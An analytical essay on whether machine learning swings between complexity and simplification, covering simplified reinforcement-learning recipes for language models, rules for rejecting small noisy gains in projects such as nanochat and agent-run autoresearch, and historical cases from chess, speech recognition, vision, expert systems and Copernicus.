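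He and colleagues acknowledge that JustRL may itself be a delicately balanced local optimum, though one with fewer parts, because two sensible changes both made it worse. They can't say which of its ingredients matter, and they tested it only on mathematics and only with models of 1.5 billion parameters. JustRL also inherits its clip limit, training questions and answer checker from DAPO. This simple recipe of late 2025 differs from the GRPO of early 2025 by keeping one of many repairs, and researchers had to try the others to find out which one to keep.

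### Rules for turning down small gains

The additions that held up in these tests tended to replace an existing part, as SwiGLU did, or to fix a known fault, as the precision fix did. Those that didn't hold up were more often general-purpose extras that gained a point or two on one benchmark. This is only a tendency, and it would have been hard to predict SwiGLU's success from it. It is safer to check whether the gain is larger than the variation between runs, and whether it persists in somebody else's code or at another size.

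Some projects turn down real gains that make the code worse. According to a guide on Mintlify, nanochat's leaderboard requires that a faster training script also work for models of other depths, not significantly bloat the code, and not be "too esoteric or hacky". The depth requirement is an easy way to reject changes that fit only one model size.

In March 2026, Karpathy gave a similar rule to AI agents in a project called autoresearch. An agent changes a training script, trains a small model, and keeps the change if the score improves. According to Verdent, a company that makes AI coding tools, Karpathy told the agents that a tiny improvement isn't worth keeping if it adds ugly complexity, and that deleting code without losing performance is always a win.

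The rule also protects against noise. If an agent tries 100 changes that do nothing and keeps each one that beats the best score so far, it will keep about four of them, because the first change has a 1 in 2 chance of setting a new best score, the second 1 in 3, and so on. If the agent instead reruns the current program before each comparison, it will keep about 50. Requiring a gain of two standard deviations of the difference between the two scores reduces that to about two. The preference for deletion then lets the agent remove the useless parts it kept, since removing them barely changes the score.

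Such a rule can reject small improvements that add up to a large one. The last 57 speedrun records up to March 2026 each cut training time by only about 1.3%, but together they halved it. Many of them also made the program harder to read. A company spending $100 million on a training run would accept some ugly code to save 1.3%, but nanochat exists partly so that people can read it, so a strict rule suits it.

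The choice is becoming more urgent as agents make more of the additions. Wang (2026) credits an AI system from the company Recursive with the June 2026 speedrun record, which cut the time from 79.7 seconds to 77.34. Prime Intellect, another AI company, published the logs of about 10,000 speedrun experiments by agents. The agents were very good at tuning settings and stacking known methods, but they struggled to find new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy wants swarms of agents to tune small models and pass the most promising changes up to larger ones. Unless the agents also try removing things along the way, the complexity added to the small models will carry over to the larger ones.

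## Does the history of machine learning run in cycles?

Reinforcement learning for language models became simpler, then more complicated, then simpler again within about three years. It is tempting to see a general rhythm here, in which complexity builds up until somebody clears it away. The best-known argument along these lines comes from Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, Sutton described four steps:

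1. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program.
2. The program improves in the short term, and the researchers find the work satisfying.
3. Progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may start to get in the way.
4. A breakthrough comes from a rival approach that uses search or learning to take advantage of more computation.

Part of the explanation is that computation gets exponentially cheaper, but researchers act as if the supply were fixed because it changes little during a typical project. Adding human knowledge then looks like the only way to improve a system. Sutton accepts that people could pursue knowledge and computation together, but in practice working on one leaves less time for the other, and people get attached to the approach they have worked on.

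These steps move in one direction, towards less human knowledge and more computation. For the history to be a cycle, complexity also has to return after the breakthrough, and somebody has to remove it again.

### Chess

Early chess programs were too slow to examine every line of play, so many used hand-written rules to pick out a few plausible moves. In 1973 David Slate and Larry Atkin at Northwestern University gave this up in Chess 4.0, which examined every legal move to a certain depth. The program and its successors won most of the American computer championships for the rest of the decade.

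Sutton's example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by massive search. Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov the year before. Its builders, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, later reported that between the matches they raised the number of special chess chips from 216 to 480 and redesigned the function that scores a position. The function went from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000, partly to fix weaknesses that Kasparov had exposed. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the extra computation and how much from the extra chess knowledge.

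The history of computer chess shows no clear stall. Programs that selected moves as people do were mostly behind by the late 1970s, and they had not led for a while and then levelled off. Hand-written scoring functions, which are also human knowledge, kept improving for another four decades. Stockfish, the leading open-source program, relied on one until 2020, when its developers added a small neural network. They removed the hand-written function only in 2024. They had trained the early networks largely on positions scored by Stockfish, so the complex part again helped to produce the data for its replacement.

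Stockfish's developers also add and remove complexity all the time, without waiting for progress to stall before they simplify. The search contains many hand-tuned rules for skipping unpromising moves. Volunteers' computers play thousands of games to test each proposed change, and the maintainers accept a change that just removes code as long as the games show no meaningful loss of strength.

Machine learning was also an old idea by the time it succeeded. Mitchell (2026), in *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell*, recounts that Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program in the 1950s that learned to score positions by playing against itself. After eight to ten hours of self-play, it could beat Samuel. Programs that learned through self-play became the best at chess and Go about 60 years later.

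### Speech recognition

Sutton writes that statistical methods won a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, against methods based on knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract. The winning methods, in this account, used hidden Markov models. Such a model treats speech as the product of a sequence of unseen states, such as the successive parts of a word. Each state has fixed probabilities of producing various sounds and of moving to various next states. The program looks for the word sequence W that maximises

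P(X | W) × P(W)

where X is the recording, P(X | W) is the probability that those words would produce it, and P(W) is how likely the words are in the first place.

The DARPA project began in 1971 with the goal of understanding connected speech from a 1,000-word vocabulary within five years, with errors of meaning in fewer than 10% of sentences. Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, describes the systems that a group at Carnegie Mellon University built:

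| System | How it used its knowledge | Test | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay-I (1972) | Separate modules for sound, grammar and meaning | Several tasks | 69% of sentences |
| Dragon (1974) | One network with transition probabilities, searching every path | Several tasks | 51% of sentences |
| Hearsay-II (1976) | Separate modules | 1,011 words | 16% by meaning |
| Harpy (1976) | One network without those probabilities, searching only the best paths | 1,011 words | 5% by meaning |

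Harpy comfortably met the goal and ran 2 to 20 times as fast as Hearsay-II. Its designers took the single network from Dragon but left out the transition probabilities, which are central to a Markov model. Harpy, the winning system of 1976, still relied on hand-built knowledge of grammar and pronunciation but organised it more simply. Reddy called speech one of the few examples in AI where adding knowledge made a system both faster and more accurate.

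Statistical methods did win, but later. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) describes how Sphinx, from 1987, used recordings of many speakers to train hidden Markov models that worked for people who weren't in the recordings. Many experts had doubted that such a simple model could represent language. Histories written in retrospect tend to simplify events, and this one groups Harpy with the hidden Markov systems, although Reddy had written in the 1970s that the systems after Dragon didn't use the Markov model.

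Speech recognisers then became more complex again. Over the next two decades, researchers added specially designed sound features, ways of adapting to each speaker, training methods aimed directly at reducing errors, and programs that combined the outputs of several recognisers. Progress took more effort, but it continued. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues reported results on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations. After training on 309 hours of speech, a system with a deep neural network got 18.5% of words wrong, while the older kind of system got 27.4% wrong. The older kind reached 18.6% when it was trained on 2,000 hours.

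These deep networks replaced only one part of the recogniser. Researchers kept the hidden Markov model around them, but could go back to more basic sound features. A later approach, called end-to-end, trains one network to turn sound into text. In 2015 an end-to-end system at Google got 10.3% of words wrong in voice searches, even with help from a separate language model, while a conventional system got 8.0% wrong. In late 2017, after adding half a dozen techniques to the original network, Google reported error rates of 5.6% for an end-to-end system and 6.7% for the best conventional one, on a newer test. For Whisper, in 2022, OpenAI went back to a fairly standard Transformer and trained it on 680,000 hours of audio. Some newer language models take in sound directly, with no separate recogniser.

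Speech research is the best example of a cycle, since simplification and accumulation followed each other at least twice. The evidence that progress stalled is the weakest part of the case.

### Computer vision

In vision, the hand-built parts were features such as SIFT, which summarises the pattern around a point in an image so that a program can recognise the same point from another angle. In 2012 AlexNet, a convolutional network by Hinton and two students, replaced such features with learned ones and won the ImageNet competition. Hinton told Mitchell that the best vision systems had been levelling off at an error rate of about 25%, and that AlexNet's was 15% or 16%.

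The competition results also suggest that progress in vision had stalled. The winning entry had an error rate of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and the best entry without a neural network in 2012 had 26.2%. Three years is a short period, but Ross Girshick and colleagues wrote in 2014 that results on PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark for locating objects in photographs, had plateaued and that the leading methods were complex combinations of systems. Their own method, R-CNN, improved the best score by more than 30%. They had an interest in describing earlier work this way, though Girshick had also worked on one of the leading older systems.

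R-CNN was simple only by comparison. One program proposed about 2,000 regions of each image, a network described each region, and further programs labelled the regions and adjusted their borders. By 2015 researchers had merged most of this into one network, but it still needed hand-set box shapes and a rule for discarding duplicate detections. In 2020 DETR, a Transformer-based system, removed both. It learned very slowly, so other researchers soon added parts to speed it up.

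The timing of the 2012 breakthrough depended on who was willing to do the work, as well as on the stall. According to Hinton, Yann LeCun had realised that neural networks could win the ImageNet competition, but the students and postdocs he asked to work on it all declined. Hinton's student Alex Krizhevsky wrote the winning code, using two graphics chips in his bedroom.

### Expert systems

An expert system is a program that applies a large number of if-then rules obtained from specialists. One of the most successful was XCON, first called R1, which checked orders for computers from the Digital Equipment Corporation and worked out where each component should go. Digital had tried and failed to write a conventional program for this. McDermott, in *The Formative Years*, describes building the first version in three months of work. Polit, in *R1 And Beyond*, and Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987),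 in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, take up the later history:

| Date | Rules |
|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 |
| September 1979 | 750 |
| About 1981 | 1,000 |
| By 1984 | 2,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

McDermott had guessed that the first version contained about half the knowledge it needed. It turned out to have a third, because handling special situations took twice as many rules as the basic task. In a trial on 50 orders, the version with 750 rules made 12 mistakes, all easy to fix.

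By 1987 about half the rules changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of such a system. Yet *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of teaching notes, credits XCON with 80,000 orders by 1986, an accuracy of 95% to 98%, and savings of about $25 million a year. Soloway and colleagues considered its performance satisfactory but found it increasingly hard to change, so the stall was in the cost of maintenance rather than in accuracy. Some of the growth came about because XCON began with one model of computer and eventually handled many.

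Digital responded by developing a new rule language, RIME, and rewriting the system in it, which gave the rules more structure. Sutton's first three steps describe XCON fairly well, but the fourth did not happen, since no learning program replaced the rules. Perhaps there was little for one to discover, because Digital's own engineers had decided which parts fitted together and could say what the right answer was.

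### Changes of direction that don't follow the pattern

Mitchell describes the history of machine learning as a series of waves, each with its own dominant approach. The reasons for the changes vary a lot. The perceptron, a simple one-layer neural network from the 1950s, lost favour after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that it couldn't represent many useful functions, such as "exactly one of these two inputs is on". A perceptron adds up the weights of the inputs that are on and fires if the total exceeds a threshold t. Each weight must exceed t for either input alone to make it fire, and t can't be negative, or it would fire with both inputs off. But then the two weights together also exceed t, so it wrongly fires when both inputs are on.

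Researchers turned from simple methods to richer ones that learned symbolic descriptions, such as the parts of an arch and the relations between them. Neural networks returned in the 1980s, when researchers showed that they could train several layers, and then lost ground to probabilistic methods that drew on statistics. Neither change was mainly a simplification. Mitchell also emphasises social forces, such as how well a researcher can persuade others to join in.

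### Where the human work went

A week after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that human ingenuity was as important as before but was now applied elsewhere. Convolutional networks work well because people built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. People also choose the architecture, assemble and label the training data, and design special chips. Brooks thinks that teaching a network about colour through millions of labels is "building knowledge in" just as much as programming that knowledge directly. He wanted researchers to count the total cost of a solution, including electricity.

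Some of Brooks's expectations were wrong. He thought that learning the fact about object positions from data would take many orders of magnitude more computation, but vision Transformers, which have much less of this knowledge built in, overtook a large ResNet the next year with less training compute. He also expected slower improvement in chips to make Sutton's approach impractical, but companies kept increasing the compute for leading models by buying far more chips. This spending supports his complaint that individuals and university departments could no longer afford such work.

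Model developers' own reports support the claim that the work moved. In 2024 Meta used a fairly standard Transformer for Llama 3 to keep training manageable. But its engineers wrote their own program for extracting text from web pages, removed duplicates at three levels, and trained classifiers to pick out good pages. The final training data was about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages. They trained the largest model on up to 16,384 chips, and one 54-day period had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Later that year, DeepSeek-V3's engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication and wrote special low-level code for them. Their report also included suggestions for chip makers.

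Reports from 2026, including those on Instella-MoE and K2-Horizon, describe more of this work in the stages after pretraining. If Patel and Han are right that progress in pretraining now comes mostly from data, much of the important design work happens outside the architecture.

Whether this counts against Sutton depends on the kind of work. He objects to work that helps with only one subject, such as a rule about king safety in chess, but a better way to remove duplicates helps a model with every subject. Making a quarter of the text mathematical is harder to classify, since it reflects a human judgement about what the model should know. Brooks's point is more damaging to the claim that fields move from complex to simple methods, because someone who counts only the parts of the network will record a simplification even when the data pipeline has grown by more than the network shrank.

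### Sutton on language models

In *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton whether large language models are an example of the bitter lesson. Sutton replied that they use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge, because they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience, by acting and seeing what happens, to overtake them. Language models would then be the losing side in the next instance of the lesson.

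Patel suggested that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience, since models further trained with reinforcement learning had already reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is about working out consequences, whereas an agent has to learn how the physical world behaves. He added that researchers could always have started from human knowledge and then scaled up, but in practice they got stuck relying on that knowledge.

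AlphaGo Master's heavy loss to AlphaGo Zero fits Sutton's view, although the amount of training may explain the result. Patel's side also has a good argument, which is that when an untrained network almost never succeeds at a task, human text makes it possible to learn from experience at all. Suppose a program makes 16 attempts at each problem and learns only if at least one succeeds. An untrained network with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt will learn from about one problem in 60,000, while a pretrained model with a 10% chance will learn from about 81% of problems (1 − 0.9¹⁶).

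Later in the same interview, Sutton said that simple general methods such as search and learning had "totally won", and called the success of language models a gratifying surprise. So language models seem to support the lesson whether they keep succeeding or something replaces them. A researcher can't use a pattern this flexible to decide what to work on next. Sutton called the lesson an observation about one 70-year period that needn't hold for the next 70 years.

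### A forecast from 2022

A prediction is a better test because nobody can adjust it to fit the outcome. In their 2022 post, Hendrycks and Woodside called a new approach a "tsunami" if it wipes out most of a field's earlier techniques, as AlexNet had in vision. They wrote that methods take less effort to use and perform much better afterwards. They thought reinforcement learning looked ready for a tsunami because it needed careful tuning of many settings and large models hadn't yet transformed it. It also often relied on two assumptions that they expected the field to abandon: that the current state contains everything relevant, and that rewards count exponentially less the later they come.

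Large models did transform the field. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained partly with PPO, came out a few months later, and by 2026 much of the most prominent work in reinforcement learning was about language models. These models take in the whole preceding text, so the first assumption matters less, and methods such as GRPO usually don't discount later rewards. The models also became much better at mathematics and programming.

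But the old algorithms are still in use. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, and researchers revived the much older REINFORCE rule. PPO also remains a common way to train walking robots in simulation. The methods are still not easy to use, judging by how much computation Khatri and colleagues needed to find out which parts of a recipe matter. Hendrycks and Woodside's forecast was right about large models but mostly wrong that older techniques would disappear, which was their reason for not basing safety research on those techniques. They also gave no date or probability, so it is hard to judge how much credit they deserve.

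The change simplified work for people who had been training agents from scratch, because a pretrained model needs fewer safeguards, but reinforcement learning was an extra stage for people who built language models. Whether an event counts as a simplification can therefore depend on which field's history one is writing.

### Copernicus and the failures nobody remembers

People who expect a simplification often cite Copernicus, who put the sun rather than the earth at the centre of the planetary system. In the usual story, astronomers kept adding epicycles (circles moving on circles) until Copernicus made them unnecessary. Cook (2024), in *Maybe Copernicus isn't coming*, points out that the new model was simpler but less accurate, and that the old epicycles were reasonable refinements for anyone who measured from the earth. Cook warns against assuming that every complicated method has a simpler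 successor. When there isn't one, the time spent looking for it is wasted. When a drastic simplification does come, it usually follows a long period of incremental work, which may lead to it faster than a direct search.

The historian Owen Gingerich recalculated planetary tables from before Copernicus and found that they used Ptolemy's original scheme, with a single epicycle for each planet, so even the pile of epicycles is largely a legend. Copernicus kept small epicycles of his own, and his predictions were about as accurate as the old ones, better than Cook's account suggests. The great improvement came when Johannes Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses and published much better tables in 1627, 84 years after Copernicus's book. An astronomer in 1550 who judged Copernicus's model by its predictions would have had little reason to adopt it.

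In hindsight, it is also easy to overlook the simple ideas that failed. Mitchell's lecture covers 75 years in an hour, so it has to leave out most of what people tried. Genetic algorithms, which had their own conferences, get a couple of sentences. Sutton chose his four examples to illustrate breakthroughs, so all of them end in one.

Such a selection can create a pattern where none exists. Suppose 100 research areas use complicated methods. Progress has stalled in 40 of them and continues in 60, and a simple method takes over in a quarter of each group, so a takeover is equally likely with or without a stall. Anyone who writes a history from only the ten areas where a simple method took over after a stall will find the pattern every time. They will miss the 30 stalled areas where no simple method took over and the 15 areas where one took over while the old methods were still improving.

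### Data that could establish a cycle

Mojtaba Yousefi and Jack Collins came closest to a systematic study in 2024. They had language models rate how well two decades of titles and abstracts from a leading vision conference fitted Sutton's principles, and found a growing emphasis on general learning methods and computation. The ratings measure what researchers wrote about, so they don't show whether simple methods beat complex ones or whether complexity came back.

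To test for a cycle, researchers would have to choose a set of benchmarks without looking at how their histories turned out. For each record-setting method, people who don't know what came next would count the designed parts, settings and hand-built rules, including those in the data pipeline. The researchers would also need to define a stall in advance, for example as three years with less than a quarter of the earlier rate of improvement. Then they could compare how often a simple method took over with and without a preceding stall. If the true rates were 50% and 25%, they would need about 58 cases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and Sutton gives only four examples in total.

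Showing that machine learning runs in cycles would also require several rises and falls in complexity within the same field, and a comparison with chance. If each new record-setting method is equally likely to be simpler or more complex than the last, the direction will change half the time, and a chart of complexity will have many peaks and valleys. A real cycle would have long climbs in complexity, with sharp drops that become more likely as improvement slows.

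Failed attempts are the hardest data to get. Stockfish's testing site is unusual in publicly recording rejected changes as well as accepted ones, including attempts to delete code. A researcher could use that record to check, at least for Stockfish, whether deletions succeed more often when progress has slowed.
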